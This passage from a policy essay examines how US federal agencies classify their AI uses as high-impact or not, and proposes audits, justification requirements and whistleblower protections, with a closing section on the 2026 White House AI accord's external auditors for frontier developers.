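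Requiring agencies to write something isn't enough, as the Justice Department's 32 identical sentences show. Das and colleagues propose that each entry give the old and new class, the responsible office and the evidence it considered, and specify whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Under that rule, the department would have had to choose one of those three for LexisNexis Accurint, and a reader could then have asked for the matching evidence. They also propose that OMB flag any statement an agency repeats across entries.

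Requiring an explanation only for downgrades gives cautious officials a reason to avoid the high-impact label in the first place. OMB could reduce this problem by also asking for a short explanation when an agency first classifies a tool in a sensitive field, such as policing or health care, as not high-impact.

### Safeguard questions whatever the final class

OMB could ask its nine safeguard questions about every deployed use on its list of uses presumed to be high-impact, even when the agency decides a use is not. The agency would not have to carry out the safeguards. It could answer that it had done no impact assessment because the rules didn't require one, but it would have to describe how errors might affect people. ICE's description of those effects was the best evidence in the file that the Hurricane Score was high-impact.

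This would add at most 110 entries to the 227 that already require these answers. Including the 28 uses that agencies moved straight to the lowest class would bring the total to 365, or about a tenth of the inventory. At half an hour per answer, the extra work would take about 620 hours. Customs and Border Protection would also have had no reason to erase its answers about the Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool.

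An official who decides that a use was never on the list would still have no obligations under the rule, so the rule should also cover any use that an agency has ever labeled risky.

### Asking whether AI contributes to the decision

OMB could replace the "principal basis" test with Sorelle Friedler's question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. California still counted zero high-risk systems in the first year of its similarly broad test, so someone would also have to check agencies' answers.

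The amount of work a trigger creates depends on what it requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 uses now outside the top class contribute to decisions about people. Applying 300 hours of safeguards to each would occupy 150 people for a year, while a five-hour assessment of each would occupy two or three. It would probably be better to require disclosure and a short assessment for any use that contributes to such a decision, and to keep the full safeguards for tools that significantly influence the outcome.

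Agencies would then argue about how much a system influences decisions, which depends on what staff do with its output. Das and colleagues want agencies to specify the conditions of human oversight: when the review happens, what evidence reviewers see, how much time and training they have, whether they can reject an output, and how people can contest the result. The VA's entries for a tool called Nediser illustrate the need for this detail. In 2024, the department compared the tool to a radiology resident whose draft reports a senior doctor reviews. In 2025, it wrote only that the tool "always requires human in the loop", which doesn't identify the human or the task.

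An agency could also test whether an AI tool influences officials' decisions. It could have officials judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output, then compare their decisions with those made in the usual way. If the tool made no difference, the agency would have good evidence for classifying it as lower risk.

### Finding systems without relying on their owners

None of these changes would reveal a system that an agency left out of its inventory. Nearly half of agencies' compliance plans under the 2024 memorandum didn't explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive, according to a review that Das and colleagues cite.

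Purchasing is an obvious place to look for AI, because an agency pays for most of its software. The Department of Agriculture, for example, has promised a purchasing checklist. It has also promised, by December 31, 2026, a process for reviewing systems that already have a security authorization when someone adds AI to them. A purchasing check misses the common case in which a vendor adds AI to a product the department already owns, and this process would cover it.

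Neither promise comes with a test of whether it works. To close the checklist recommendation, USDA OIG requires the technology office to send the department's chief financial officer a copy of the "developed and implemented" checklist. It would be better to pick 50 recent purchases that contain AI and count how many the checklist caught.

Each kind of record has blind spots:

- Contracts often describe a result and not the technology behind it, as the IRS found. Agencies could require vendors to declare any AI in a product and to report when they add it later. Vendors might then declare everything, to be safe.
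- Network logs can show which offices connect to outside AI services. They would help find chatbots that staff use without approval, but not AI that a contractor runs on its own computers, and they don't show what the AI is for.
- Security authorizations often cover a large system with many parts, so an authorization doesn't show that anyone reviewed the AI inside it.

Auditors could also check AI inventories against privacy notices. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency that keeps certain records about people must publish a system of records notice. According to *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026), the agency must tell the public in this notice what records it collects, about whom and why, and who outside the agency will see them. If a benefits office lists no AI in its inventory but discloses in its notice that it sends claimants' records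 to a contractor for fraud analysis, an auditor would know to ask whether the contractor uses AI.

Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, including Friedler, tried this kind of matching in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026). They compared the inventory with system of records notices and with information collection requests, which agencies file to get OMB's approval to collect information from the public. They also linked 2024 inventory entries to 2025 ones, using general record-matching methods. According to Das and colleagues' summary of the results, systems were difficult to track across the three sources and over time because entries had no permanent IDs, the sources described systems at different levels of detail, and the inventory came out only once a year.

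The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles to matching than of the number of systems matching would find. One obstacle is that an inventory entry might cover one model, while a privacy notice covers a database that ten models use. Requiring each entry to cite the relevant notice would remove much of the guesswork.

Even then, privacy records would cover only part of the inventory. Agencies reported using personal information in 22.8% of the 2025 entries where they had to answer the question. The notices may also contain little about AI. GAO found that OMB's guidance doesn't tell agencies how to assess the privacy risks of AI systems.

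*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) instead looks for signs of AI-written text in public documents. This can reveal everyday use that no contract or inventory mentions, though contracts and inventories are, according to the study, more reliable and detailed. The method would detect an office that drafts its reports with a chatbot, but not an office that uses AI to score prisoners.

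People affected by a system may also know things that its owner leaves out. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) suggests that Canada add a public comment period before agencies begin sensitive uses of AI, and require them to respond substantively to the comments. The same rule in the United States would let a prisoner or a lawyer contradict an agency's description of how staff use a score. But it would delay useful tools, and agencies could answer comments with stock replies.

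### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of 300 entries from outside the top class each year would measure how common misclassification is and give agencies more reason to classify their systems correctly. Each use would have about a one in ten chance of being audited in any year, and about a 39% chance over five years.

If each audit took 20 hours, the sample would need about three full-time auditors. Audits may take longer, because agencies often don't have the records. Only 17.2% of the 2024 entries reported complete documentation, such as performance metrics and intended use, and 16.3% reported none. Auditors should choose the sample without warning and ask for records from before the selection date, since an office could otherwise write its justification after learning of the audit.

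Pollution control offers good evidence on how to set up audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

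For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The second team could also repeat a physical measurement, whereas two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a score is a principal basis for a decision, with no measurement to settle the question. Audits of classifications would therefore probably improve accuracy by less than 80%. They should work best on facts that a second reviewer can check, such as whether officials opened the low-ranked applications.

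### Protecting staff and penalizing false labels

Staff who use a tool know whether anyone reads the files it ranks low. Federal law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. An employee who thinks a supervisor has misread "principal basis" may not be sure whether the law protects reporting it. OMB could state that reporting a misclassification in good faith is a protected disclosure, and let staff send the report to the inspector general without going through the chief AI officer.

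Under California's SB 53, an AI developer may not punish employees who work on its most serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The act gives less protection to people in other roles, even if they notice a problem first. A manager may also find another reason to dismiss a protected employee.

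Fines are an awkward penalty for public agencies because they only move public money from one account to another. Taking away an agency's discretion would work better. For two years after failing an audit, an agency could need OMB's approval to classify any use as less than high-impact. A use with no specific reason on file for its lower classification could count as high-impact until the agency supplied one. Agencies would then have a stronger incentive to give reasons than they do today, and auditors wouldn't have to prove bad faith.

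### The White House accord and its auditors

Frontier developers are about to get outside auditors of their own. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

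The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

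Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start a month before the standards are due. The early start could be useful if an auditor tells a company that its draft standards are too weak. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm may not objectively judge controls it helped design.

It is unclear from the published wording whether auditors can examine a classification. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which is broad enough to include checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The rest of the wording is narrower. The controls are supposed to ensure that models don't access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and the board committee will review compliance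 with the accord. Desai describes the auditors' task as assessing whether the safeguards work.

At Anthropic in August, an auditor limited to compliance could have confirmed that the right officials signed the risk report and that the board received it, and the company would have passed. Only an auditor who could see the private estimate of 1.97 and had permission to comment on it could have objected to the phrase "less than a factor of 2".

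Each company can currently decide how much its auditor may examine. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points open. One company could meet the commitment with a three-month investigation and another with a one-week review of paperwork.

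There is a case for starting with a voluntary accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. It also fits the administration's policy, since Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The deal was probably months faster than a law would have been, and nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like.

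Companies that choose and pay their own auditors repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The task force could ask them to pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few audit firms have the skills and developers would resist sharing secrets with an auditor they hadn't chosen. It would be easier to have a second team recheck a few findings. At a minimum, each company could publish the scope of its audit, including whether it covers decisions that a model is below a threshold, and state whether the auditor may publish a disagreement.

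### The case against heavier rules

Every new check takes time from staff who already have too little. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies, including those whose tools matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to build safeguards that well-funded agencies can afford. If OMB required more reports without providing staff, those smaller agencies might give up useful tools or fill in the forms carelessly.

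Approval steps can also cause growing delays. Suppose a chief AI officer's team can review 20 purchases a week and receives 25. After a year, 260 are waiting, and a new request takes about 13 weeks to reach the front. Offices would then have a strong reason to describe their software as something other than AI. A quick first check that sends only the risky purchases to full review would avoid most of the delay, though someone would still have to decide which purchases are risky.

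The most serious objection is that people disclose less when they are punished for disclosing. If ICE's frank answer about the Hurricane Score had led directly to a penalty, the next office would have copied the Justice Department's answer about governance practices. Developers face the same choice when deciding how much to say about a close call in a public report.

Since the 1990s, the EPA has tried to solve this problem by reducing penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and fix their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Leniency may therefore lead agencies to admit to many late forms but few serious errors. An amnesty for agencies that correct their own labels would be worthwhile, but it would need to be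 combined with random audits, and agencies should be penalized for false or missing answers, not for truthful answers that reveal problems.
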